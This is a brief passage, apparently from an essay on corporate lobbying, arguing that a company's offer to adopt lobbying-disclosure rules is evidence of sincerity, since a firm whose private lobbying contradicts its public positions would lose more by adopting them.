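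A company whose lobbying already matches its public statements would lose little by adopting these rules, though it would have to publish some embarrassing compromises and might give up some bargaining power. A company that privately opposes bills it publicly supports would lose much more. An offer to adopt the rules would therefore be fairly good evidence of sincerity, if someone outside the company could check the reports and refuse to weaken the rules.
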